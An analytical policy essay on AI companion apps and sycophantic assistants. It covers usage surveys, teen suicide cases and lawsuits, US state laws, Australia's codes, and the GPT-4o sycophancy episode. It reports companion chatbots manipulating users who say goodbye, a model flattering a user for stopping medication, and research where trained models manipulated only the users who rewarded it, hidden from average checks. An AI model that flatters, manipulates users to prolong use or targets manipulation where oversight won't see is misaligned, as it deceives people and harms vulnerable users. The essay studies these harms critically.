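Estimates of how many people use AI companions vary, largely because surveys count different things. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that half of American teenagers used one regularly. The survey defined companions as digital friends or characters that people could text or talk with whenever they wanted. This definition included ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Pew Research Center asked about particular uses that autumn and found that only 16% of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that 59% had used ChatGPT and 9% Character.AI.

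In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that a third had used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, those who had used AI this way gave the companionship a middling rating.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "companion users". This is a broad count, because it includes people who had used a chatbot only for amusement. Of these companion users, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of all online adults. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives a figure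 similar to the 5%, with 4% of adults using chatbots for companionship. Pew also reported in 2026 that one in five adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots.

People mostly use AI companions for ordinary reasons. About a third of teenage users in the 2025 survey wanted social interaction, and a similar share found companions entertaining, according to Education Week (2025). More than one in ten had sought emotional support or mental health advice.

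It isn't clear that most of these people have formed a habit. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 20% of American children who used AI, and 42% of those who used it daily, thought a month without it would be hard. But the question covered every use of AI, including homework. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a later survey in which only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4% of young people chose ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without. Asked how much they would miss talking to AI about personal matters, 24% of Elon's adult companion users said a lot and 36% said not at all.

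### Evidence of benefit and harm

Companions can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, a short chat with a companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a week-long study, participants also felt less lonely after each day's chat. A week is too short to show whether companions gradually replace friends.

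Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have found help elsewhere. Still, a rule that took Replika away from such people could do serious harm.

The best evidence of manipulation comes from another study by De Freitas and colleagues, on how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. A language model played the user in 1,200 conversations on six popular apps. On five of the apps, 37% of the goodbyes got a manipulative reply. In some replies, the character complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at a photograph the user hadn't seen yet, and in a few it described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a company can evidently build a companion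 without them.

The researchers then tested these replies on about 3,300 American adults. After a manipulative reply, people sent up to 14 times as many messages as they did after a neutral one. People who got a neutral reply sent hardly any, so the absolute increase was smaller than that ratio suggests. But participants stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, which suggests that the tactic makes people use companions for longer than they want to. The experiments lasted minutes, so they can't show how months of such replies affect people.

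Evidence on longer use is harder to interpret. Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and analysed chats that 244 of them donated. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, particularly if they used it heavily and had little support offline. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who rarely or never used it. Lonely people have more reason to seek out a companion, so these patterns could appear even if companions did no harm.

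### The deaths of teenagers

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of romantic and sexual conversations with a Character.AI character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. Other parents also sued. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana was 13 when she started using chatbots and died by suicide within a year. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families, including Garcia's.

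Individual suicides by teenagers who used AI companions can't show whether companions raise the suicide rate. The United States has about 21 million people aged 13 to 17. If 9% of them have used Character.AI, that is 1.9 million teenagers. At a suicide rate of about 7 per 100,000 a year, roughly 130 of them would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. Chat records can still show that a company failed a particular child, for example by letting a romantic role-play continue after he had written about killing himself.

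Politicians responded to the parents much more than to the surveys. Raine's father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and within six weeks California had passed a law on AI companions and two senators had introduced a bill to ban them for minors nationwide.

### State laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill on AI companions in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter one, AB 1064, on the same day. He said that AB 1064 might amount to a ban on companions for minors.

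| Bill | Main rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companies must disclose that the companion is AI and respond to signs of suicide risk, with extra rules for known minors | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 1064 | No companions for minors unless they are not foreseeably capable of certain harms | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | No companions for minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that they are capable of certain harms | Takes effect in 2027 |
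| Arizona HB 2311 | Protection of minors from extreme harms | Vetoed in June 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Companies must determine each user's age or treat every user as a child | Signed in September 2026, with most duties from July 2027 |

Connecticut's rule is close to the one Newsom rejected. No company can guarantee that a language model will never produce a harmful reply, so a strict court could read the rule's phrase "capable of" as a ban, while a lenient court might require only sensible precautions.

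SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, replaces SB 243's rules for minors with much more detailed ones. Companies whose chatbots are open to children must assess the risks before release and pay for independent audits (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). They must also turn off long-term memory and push notifications for children by default. OpenAI supported the bill. It may have preferred one demanding law it could afford to follow to more lawsuits, and the costs will be harder for small competitors to bear.

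A company that identifies and excludes minors escapes nearly all of these duties. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because it might lead to a ban for minors, but SB 1119 could have a similar effect if smaller companies decide that children aren't worth the expense.

Twelve states had passed laws on AI companions by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to refer people who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services. Several also forbid companies to present a chatbot as a mental health professional, and Colorado extends this to other licensed professionals, such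 as lawyers. Ten of the twelve add protections for minors, such as blocks on sexually explicit content and on points or rewards for longer use. New York, one of the other two, passed a separate law for children in October.

Some of these requirements will probably do little. Five states require AI companions to remind all users every three hours that they are talking to AI, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Someone who has chosen a chatbot's name and personality presumably knows that already.

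Most proposals failed. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, by Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants stricter laws, lists 38 that failed in the first five months of 2026. The group classed 21 of them as protecting minors from manipulative features. It listed eight laws as enacted and put only two in that category. The other six dealt with extreme harms, such as encouraging suicide. Legislators evidently found it easier to agree on rules against rare, extreme harms than on rules that would change how companions usually work, although SB 1119 later included some rules of the second kind.

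### Congress and the threat to state laws

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors nationwide and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, including adults'. Congress hadn't passed it by mid-November 2026.

The House and Senate have developed rival packages on children's online safety. In June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. According to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026), the act would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and would let states keep stronger protections. A bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general still feared it would limit what they could enforce.

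In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package, which includes "family accounts" that would let parents manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Unlike the House version, the package would also require tech companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. Several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

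State laws on AI companions could be traded away in a federal deal. In June the White House offered to support federal child safety laws if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). In September three senators were negotiating a separate bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. It would also override state AI laws, but nobody had published its text (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it isn't known whether companion laws would survive it.

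Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that by 17 November senators hoped to attach one child safety measure to the annual defence bill. The measure would let victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms that promoted or facilitated the abuse, so it wouldn't set general rules for AI companions.

### Australia's codes

Australia already has national rules for AI companions, separate from its age limits for social media accounts. Under industry codes that took effect in March 2026, companies whose companions can produce sexual content or encourage self-harm must check users' ages and keep that material from under-18s. The regulator, eSafety, can seek fines against companies that don't comply.

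The codes are narrower than Connecticut's law because they restrict only particular kinds of conversation. A 14-year-old in Sydney may still have an AI friend that remembers her birthday. The codes therefore avoid much of the argument about whether such friendships are bad for children, but they do nothing about dependence on them.

### An argument in five premises

The case that democracies can restrict companions successfully depends on five claims:

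1. Voters see children as harmed.
2. Adult users will not organise against limits.
3. Legislators can define the product.
4. Substitutes, including downloadable models, are not worse.
5. Authorities can enforce the rule.

The first two concern whether a rule can pass and survive. The others matter more to whether it would do any good.

### Do voters see children as harmed?

Americans probably think chatbots do children more harm than good. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Yam (2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social or mental health support. The question wasn't specifically about children, but adults usually worry more about children than about each other. Politicians in both parties seem to agree. Besides the GUARD Act, pairs of senators from opposite parties introduced bills on children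 and chatbots in June and July 2026.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against moral panic and argues that legislators always react to new technologies by reflexively trying to protect children. This is a fair objection to the quality of the laws, but legislators can pass a bill out of panic as easily as on good evidence.

A more serious political problem is that parents may want to restrict AI companions but keep homework tools. South Korean parents supported a gaming curfew until it threatened Minecraft. American parents could likewise turn against a companion law if it also blocks the chatbots their children use for homework.

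### Would adult users organise?

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no real age checks. Within days, Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Many were paying subscribers, and some said they felt as if they had lost a partner. Users complained publicly, demanded refunds and left bad reviews. Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services.

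In late March Luka restored the old version for people who had joined before 1 February. Adult users had organised against a limit and won in about seven weeks. Like a generational tobacco ban, the compromise spared existing users.

Replika's users had some advantages that voters lack. They had only one company to persuade, could cancel their subscriptions, and already met on the same forum. A legislator with a few hundred companion users in her district has less to fear from them than the company did. Many users would also be embarrassed to explain at a public hearing why they need an AI companion.

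But 4% of American adults is about 10 million people, and the most attached of them would care about a ban far more than its supporters would. American motorcyclists, another small minority, got many helmet laws repealed. Companion users would also have allies, since companies and civil liberties groups already oppose some of these bills. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to a federal bill even though it concerns children (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*).

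On 29 October 2025, the day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then ended their access to these chats by 25 November, offering them other features such as interactive stories. Many teenagers complained online, but the company went ahead on schedule.

Character.AI said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, and parents were suing it, so keeping minors was no longer worth the legal risk. Replika would have lost many of its best customers if it had kept its restrictions. Neither episode involved a vote, but they suggest that adult users can defend a feature they love, which teenagers mostly can't do. No state has yet tested this by taking companions away from adults.

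### Can legislators define a companion?

California defines an AI companion as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. Eichen and Leong think this definition will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use even broader wording, which covers any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", according to Tobey and colleagues. Those laws exempt business tools and other narrow uses.

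A definition limited to apps sold as companions would be easier to apply but would miss most companion use. Among Elon's adult companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. American teenagers show a similar gap. A company could also avoid a narrow definition by calling its product an assistant without changing its personality.

Legislators can write a workable definition of AI companions, but it will usually cover ChatGPT. That makes the law harder to pass, because it then affects much larger companies and many more users, and Google has already lobbied over which products such laws cover. Regulating specific features instead would avoid part of the problem. A rule could forbid sexual role-play with minors or manipulative replies when a user says goodbye, whatever the company calls the chatbot.

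### Where would users go?

A child who loses access to Character.AI can talk to a general-purpose assistant, find a website with weaker safeguards, scroll through videos or see a friend. If 70 of every 100 excluded children switch to something else, and the other 30 suffer no harm, the rule increases total harm only if the substitutes are on average more than 1.43 times as harmful as Character.AI. Most substitutes probably aren't. Scrolling may be unhelpful in the long run, but it doesn't simulate a romantic relationship, and six in ten of the young people Gallup surveyed already scroll often or always when lonely.

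Downloadable models are more worrying. Anyone with a good enough computer can run one at home, with no age check, no filter on sexual content and no referral to a crisis line. No regulator can change the model afterwards, and parents would have nobody obvious to sue. But the developer earns nothing from longer conversations on someone else's computer, so it has less reason to train the model to keep users talking when they say goodbye.

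Few 13-year-olds will set up their own model, but websites can run one for them. These sites are the closest equivalent to Australia's illegal vapes, since they sell what legal companies are not allowed to sell. Adults who want erotic role-play would have more money, more skill and a stronger reason to find them than 13-year-olds do. Some Replika users moved to other apps in 2023, when there were far fewer to choose from.

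It isn't clear what Character.AI's teenage users turned to after they left. Until someone follows such a group for several months, the claim that the substitutes are no worse is plausible for most children but unproven for the few who were most attached to their chatbots.

### Can anyone enforce the rule?

Existing age limits don't seem to work well. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute reports that nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12, and more than a third of 9-year-olds, have used a chatbot or companion.

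SB 1119 relies on a different system, created by another California law, in which phones and computers must collect a user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to each app. This spares adults from showing identity documents to every chatbot company. But it depends on the age someone typed in during setup, and a child may borrow a parent's laptop. The age check may therefore be easier for a child to fool in an app than on the web, where draft state rules for chatbots reject a typed-in age and suggest facial age estimates, government identification, or cryptographic methods that prove only whether a person is a minor.

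Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate ages in some circumstances. Most of the other states apply their protections only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. Ambrose considers age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media and would rather rely on parental controls and industry standards, but parents can't use controls on a companion they don't know about.

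Authorities can check a chatbot's behaviour more easily than its users' ages. De Freitas and colleagues did this by using software to say goodbye to chatbots 1,200 times. A state attorney general could use test accounts to claim to be 14, mention suicide or ask for sexual role-play, and could repeat the test after every update. Belgium's gambling regulator had no similarly easy way to check thousands of games. A chatbot can give different replies to the same message, so the law would need to specify how many failures are allowed.

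SB 243 also lets injured users sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on busy public officials.

### Prospects for minors and adults

The evidence supports different forecasts for a strict rule that covers minors and one that covers adults:

| Test | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| It passes | Yes, in several states | Unlikely soon |
| It survives | Probably, unless Congress or the courts intervene | Doubtful |
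| The authorities enforce it | Partly | Partly for features, hardly at all for a ban |
| It reduces harm overall | Probably a little | Unknown for a ban, plausible for a rule on manipulation |

Laws that restrict AI companions for minors may be harder to keep than they were to pass. After California's first law took effect, legislators made its protections for children stricter instead of repealing them, which suggests that the protections may last. Courts could still block them. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case wasn't ready to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but that was an early ruling by one trial judge. A rule that bars teenagers from all companion conversations would probably be easier to challenge than one that bars chatbots from sexual role-play with teenagers.

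Enforcement for minors will probably go as it did with social media in Australia, where a law made some difference but most children kept using the platforms. But a child who gets past an age check may still benefit from rules that protect all users, such as a working crisis protocol. The benefit will probably be largest for a small number of children in real danger, and may be too small overall to show up in surveys of average wellbeing.

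For adults, states have mostly passed disclosure rules, crisis protocols and bans on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. These rules will probably last because users barely notice them, and test accounts make them fairly easy to enforce. A ban on romantic companions would be harder to keep and enforce, because users would notice at once and could find a substitute within minutes. Some users might also lose the only thing that makes them feel less alone.

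For adults, a ban on manipulative replies to a goodbye has a better chance of passing all four tests. Replika's users fought for erotic role-play because they enjoyed it, whereas the participants in De Freitas's experiments didn't enjoy the replies that kept them talking. Companies might lose some usage, but their customers seem very unlikely to demand those replies back.

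## General-purpose assistants tuned for engagement

Many users like a chatbot that tells them they are right, so flattery is harder to restrict than begging users not to leave, a tactic they are unlikely to defend. Flattery is especially hard to restrict in a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot offered for any task, because the same ChatGPT that checks a man's spreadsheet may also assure him that he was right to stop speaking to his brother.

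Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Critics suspect that it comes partly from engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a product so that people use it longer or more often.

### How an assistant comes to flatter

A company can produce a flattering assistant without meaning to. It trains the model on judgments about which answers are better, and some of these come from users who click thumbs up or down. Suppose that 60% of users approve of an honest answer about their business plan and 66% approve of a flattering one. The gap is only six percentage points, but training on those ratings alone would push the model towards flattery with everyone.

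Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found in 2023 that people comparing two answers tended to prefer the one that matched the user's stated views. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation, even when those users were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. A company that checked only the average conversation could miss the manipulation.

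Companies also test new versions on real users. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it gives a promising version of ChatGPT to a small number of people and looks at their ratings and "usage patterns". That August it said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for, but that it also paid attention to whether they came back daily, weekly or monthly. Companies can't tell from a count of visits whether people come back because an assistant is useful or because it flatters them.

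Memory, which lets an assistant use what it learned in earlier conversations, gives people another reason to return. They don't have to explain their job or their illness again, as they would if they switched to a rival.

Advertising can make long conversations profitable for the company that runs an assistant. Suppose each answer costs the company 0.2 cents and brings in 0.5 cents from adverts. Another 1,000 messages from a free user would earn it $3, while the same messages from a subscriber on a flat fee would cost it $2. Subscriptions still give the company some reason to encourage use, since people who use an assistant often are less likely to cancel. OpenAI began showing adverts to users of its Free and Go plans in February 2026, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026).

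The evidence for these four causes is uneven:

| Possible cause | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | OpenAI added them as a training signal before a flattering update in April 2025 | Ratings still make today's assistants more flattering |
| Tests on users | OpenAI looks at usage patterns and return visits | Companies choose flattering versions because people return to them |
| Memory | OpenAI saw it worsen flattery in some cases, but not broadly | Companies use it to make people attached |
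| Advertising | ChatGPT shows adverts to some users | Adverts have changed how it answers |

The second inference has some support. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that testers of the version behind the April update were more likely to return daily, and that OpenAI released it despite staff concerns about its tone. The newspaper also reported that the head of ChatGPT later set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

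The companies deny that they are trying to hold people's attention. When OpenAI announced its plan for adverts, it said it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic writes in its published principles that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. In February 2026 it also promised to keep adverts out of Claude, partly because adverts would reward the company for keeping people talking. Outsiders can't easily check such statements, because they can't see what a company rewards in training or why it chose one version of a model over another.

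### Preferring an assistant that may do harm

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the person's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's users had judged against the poster, the models still sided with the poster about half the time.

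The researchers then ran experiments with about 1,600 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced afterward that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again.

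This is good evidence that a single conversation can change what people intend to do. It doesn't show that fewer of them apologised in the end, and some may have been in the right. More worrying for regulators, participants judged the two chatbots about equally objective, so people may not notice the feature that a law would protect them from.

A 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end, people who had used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable.

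Newspapers often reported the link between heavy use and loneliness as evidence that heavy use makes people lonely, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so the loneliness may have come first. They did assign voices and topics, which had smaller and mixed effects. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

In experiments published in late 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. The experiments involved more than 3,500 people. After a month, regular conversations had brought no clear benefit to people's psychological or social health. People enjoyed the chatbot less as the weeks passed, yet showed growing signs of attachment to it. This pattern is typical of habit-forming products, though a month is a short time to form a habit.

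Serious cases seem to make up a small share of use but still involve many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. In early 2026, Sharma and three colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs or making their decisions for them, and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000. But users rated conversations with more potential for this kind of harm more highly, so a company that trained a model on those ratings without correcting for this could make the problem worse.

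### The rise and retirement of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model praised poor ideas so lavishly that users posted examples as jokes. Other responses were alarming, such as one congratulating someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check (quoted in Willison, 2025). *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on the episode, argues that training on such ratings, or comparing versions by testing them on users, will always push a model toward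 sycophancy. That is probably too strong, because a company can give ratings little weight and test for flattery separately. OpenAI's launch checks did not include such a test at the time.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Loud protests from users led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Some users had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) reports that some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

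OpenAI retired GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity because people on the free plan couldn't choose it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Some users began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*), which they could do because OpenAI still sold software developers access to the model (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

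Attached users won a reprieve of about six months, much as Replika's users had won back their erotic role-play, but they lost in the end. In April users had mocked a version that flattered them too much, and in August some missed one that was warmer than its replacement, so their protest doesn't show that people want to be flattered. A rule against crude flattery might meet little resistance, but users would probably resist one that made assistants cold.

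### New York's law and the problem of scope

Legislators have to decide which chatbots a law covers before they can regulate flattery. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) identifies three common ways to define a companion chatbot. New York's newest law uses a fourth, which is broader than any of them:

| What the definition depends on | Example | Does it cover ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
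| What the company designed or marketed the chatbot for | The proposed federal GUARD Act | Open to argument |
| How it behaves, such as asking unprompted about feelings | New York's 2025 law on companions | Open to argument |
| Whether it is capable of a social relationship | California's SB 243 | Probably |
| Whether it gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" | New York's S9051B | Yes |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that replies in speech or writing, although news reports described it as a law on companion chatbots. The legislature kept the scope of the January draft, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), which had used almost the same words to define an "advanced chatbot".

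The law bars 12 kinds of feature for under-18s. Some of the bans are uncontroversial, such as the one on encouraging self-harm. Others cover ways assistants ordinarily talk, including flattery, personal opinions and unprompted questions about feelings. An assistant also can't use personal or health information that a child gave it in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. If a 15-year-old mentions her dyslexia on Monday, she may have to mention it again on Tuesday. Nor can an assistant suggest that it is a human character, so a history exercise in which it plays Abraham Lincoln could break the law.

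The three exemptions cover customer service bots, systems that businesses use internally, and tools for efficiency, research or technical help, the last only if they can't respond on other topics. ChatGPT doesn't qualify as a research tool because it also discusses other topics, such as break-ups.

The law also affects adults. A company may offer them the barred features only after checking their age, and it can't take their word that they are over 18. An adult who refuses the check would have to use the version meant for children. Each violation can cost a company up to $25,000, and only the state attorney general can sue.

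*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a statement by the Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected to an earlier version of the bill. It warned that the bill would cover an AI tutor that says, "I think you did a great job on that answer." It also complained that the bill didn't exempt schools and that pupils who can't afford private tutors would lose most.

Legislators met some of the group's objections. They dropped a ban on the words "I", "my" and "me", removed individuals' right to sue and added the exemption for research and technical tools. But they made the bill stricter on flattery. The January draft barred flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety, while the final law bars all flattery without defining it. The Assembly still passed the bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

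Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The attorney general can clarify this through regulations. To address this problem, a Californian proposal would have counted validation as sycophantic only if it served a particular primary purpose, according to the California State Assembly. That would protect honest praise, but the state would have to prove why a model had praised someone.

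Vague terms also make a law easier to challenge. Hawaii's attorney general warned legislators in February that a ban on chatbot statements that "simulate emotional dependence" might be too vague and might infringe free speech. The warning appears in *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026), a collection of the evidence for one hearing. New York's rules on opinions and flattery seem open to the same challenge.

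### Google's part in the state bills

Google also testified at that Hawaii hearing, supporting the bill, SB 3001, but asking for amendments. It wanted chatbots to remind users that they were talking to AI every three hours instead of every hour, and it wanted to delete a provision that it said would let individuals sue. It also asked legislators to narrow the definition so that the bill wouldn't cover AI built into other products. Its examples were Google Maps and Google Docs, where a reminder every few hours would be unnecessary. But an exemption for built-in AI could also cover a chatbot inside a social media app.

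By 18 March the bill required reminders for minors every three hours and let only the attorney general enforce it (Gluck and Fryc, 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*). Google may not be solely responsible for these terms, because California and New York already used the three-hour interval.

Similar bills appeared in five other states. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that all but Georgia's exempted chatbots within another service, and that Google had supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. The shared wording suggests coordination, but it doesn't prove that Google wrote the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said that he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

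Companies gain from supporting a mild law if it makes legislators less willing to pass a strict one. That may be why some of the people most worried about chatbots opposed Colorado's bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1263* (2026) lists Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter had died by suicide after using chatbots, among those who testified against it, along with Mothers Against Media Addiction and the National Parents Union. The state's parent-teacher association testified in favour. The summary doesn't give the opponents' reasons, but Transformer reports that safety advocates considered such bills too weak. The committee approved the bill by five votes to none.

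A company can help to pass a restriction and focus its efforts on how the law defines what is restricted. This complicates the usual picture, in which concentrated interests block restrictions.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults about ChatGPT's safety. Iowa says ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

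OpenAI replied that it has safeguards for teenagers and reminds people to take breaks. It said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. Some teenagers could still be heavy users. If 95 teenagers spent 10 minutes a day and five spent 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes.

The lawsuits avoid the problem of scope, because a consumer protection law covers any product that a company misrepresents. The states have to show that OpenAI misled people, but they don't have to define a companion or say how much flattery is too much. OpenAI's internal documents could settle whether it misled people, as the tobacco companies' papers did in their cases. The lawsuits could also reveal whether OpenAI rewarded return visits, which would confirm or refute some of the inferences about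 engagement.

### Why adults are a harder case

None of the conditions that helped earlier restrictions clearly applies to adults who use assistants. One of those conditions was a visible bystander, such as the bar staff for whom Irish unions campaigned. In Cheng's experiment, the person who may never get an apology is a kind of bystander, but she won't know that a chatbot was involved, and no union will campaign for her.

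Assistants are also much more useful than cigarettes or slot machines. Pew found that people use them mainly for search and work, and that few use them for companionship. Employers would also oppose any rule that made assistants worse at work. They might welcome less flattery, though, since praise for a faulty forecast doesn't help a manager.

Sycophancy is also harder to measure than the sugar that British drinks companies removed to avoid a levy, because the same sentence can be flattery to one person and accurate praise to another. Few legislatures had tried to regulate it by early 2026. Gluck and Fryc's March tracker covers 18 chatbot bills and marks only two, both from Washington State, as dealing with sycophancy.

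Some users may want limits on these assistants, as many people do on social media. But users who want less flattery can often ask the assistant for less, and since December 2025 ChatGPT has let people choose how warm and enthusiastic it sounds. These options help only users who know they have a problem.

### Four options for adults

Four milder approaches would leave adults free to use any assistant. The ratings below are forecasts, since no democracy has tried any of them on assistants for long:

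| Option | Passes | Survives | Authorities can enforce it | Reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on advertising inside chats | Possibly, while adverts are new | Doubtful in American courts | Easily | Uncertain |
| Audits of training goals | Probably in some states | Probably | Only with expert staff | Modestly |
| Protective default settings | Probably | Probably, if users can change them | Easily | A little |
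| A duty of care | With difficulty | Depends on the courts | Slowly, through lawsuits | Perhaps the most, but unpredictably |

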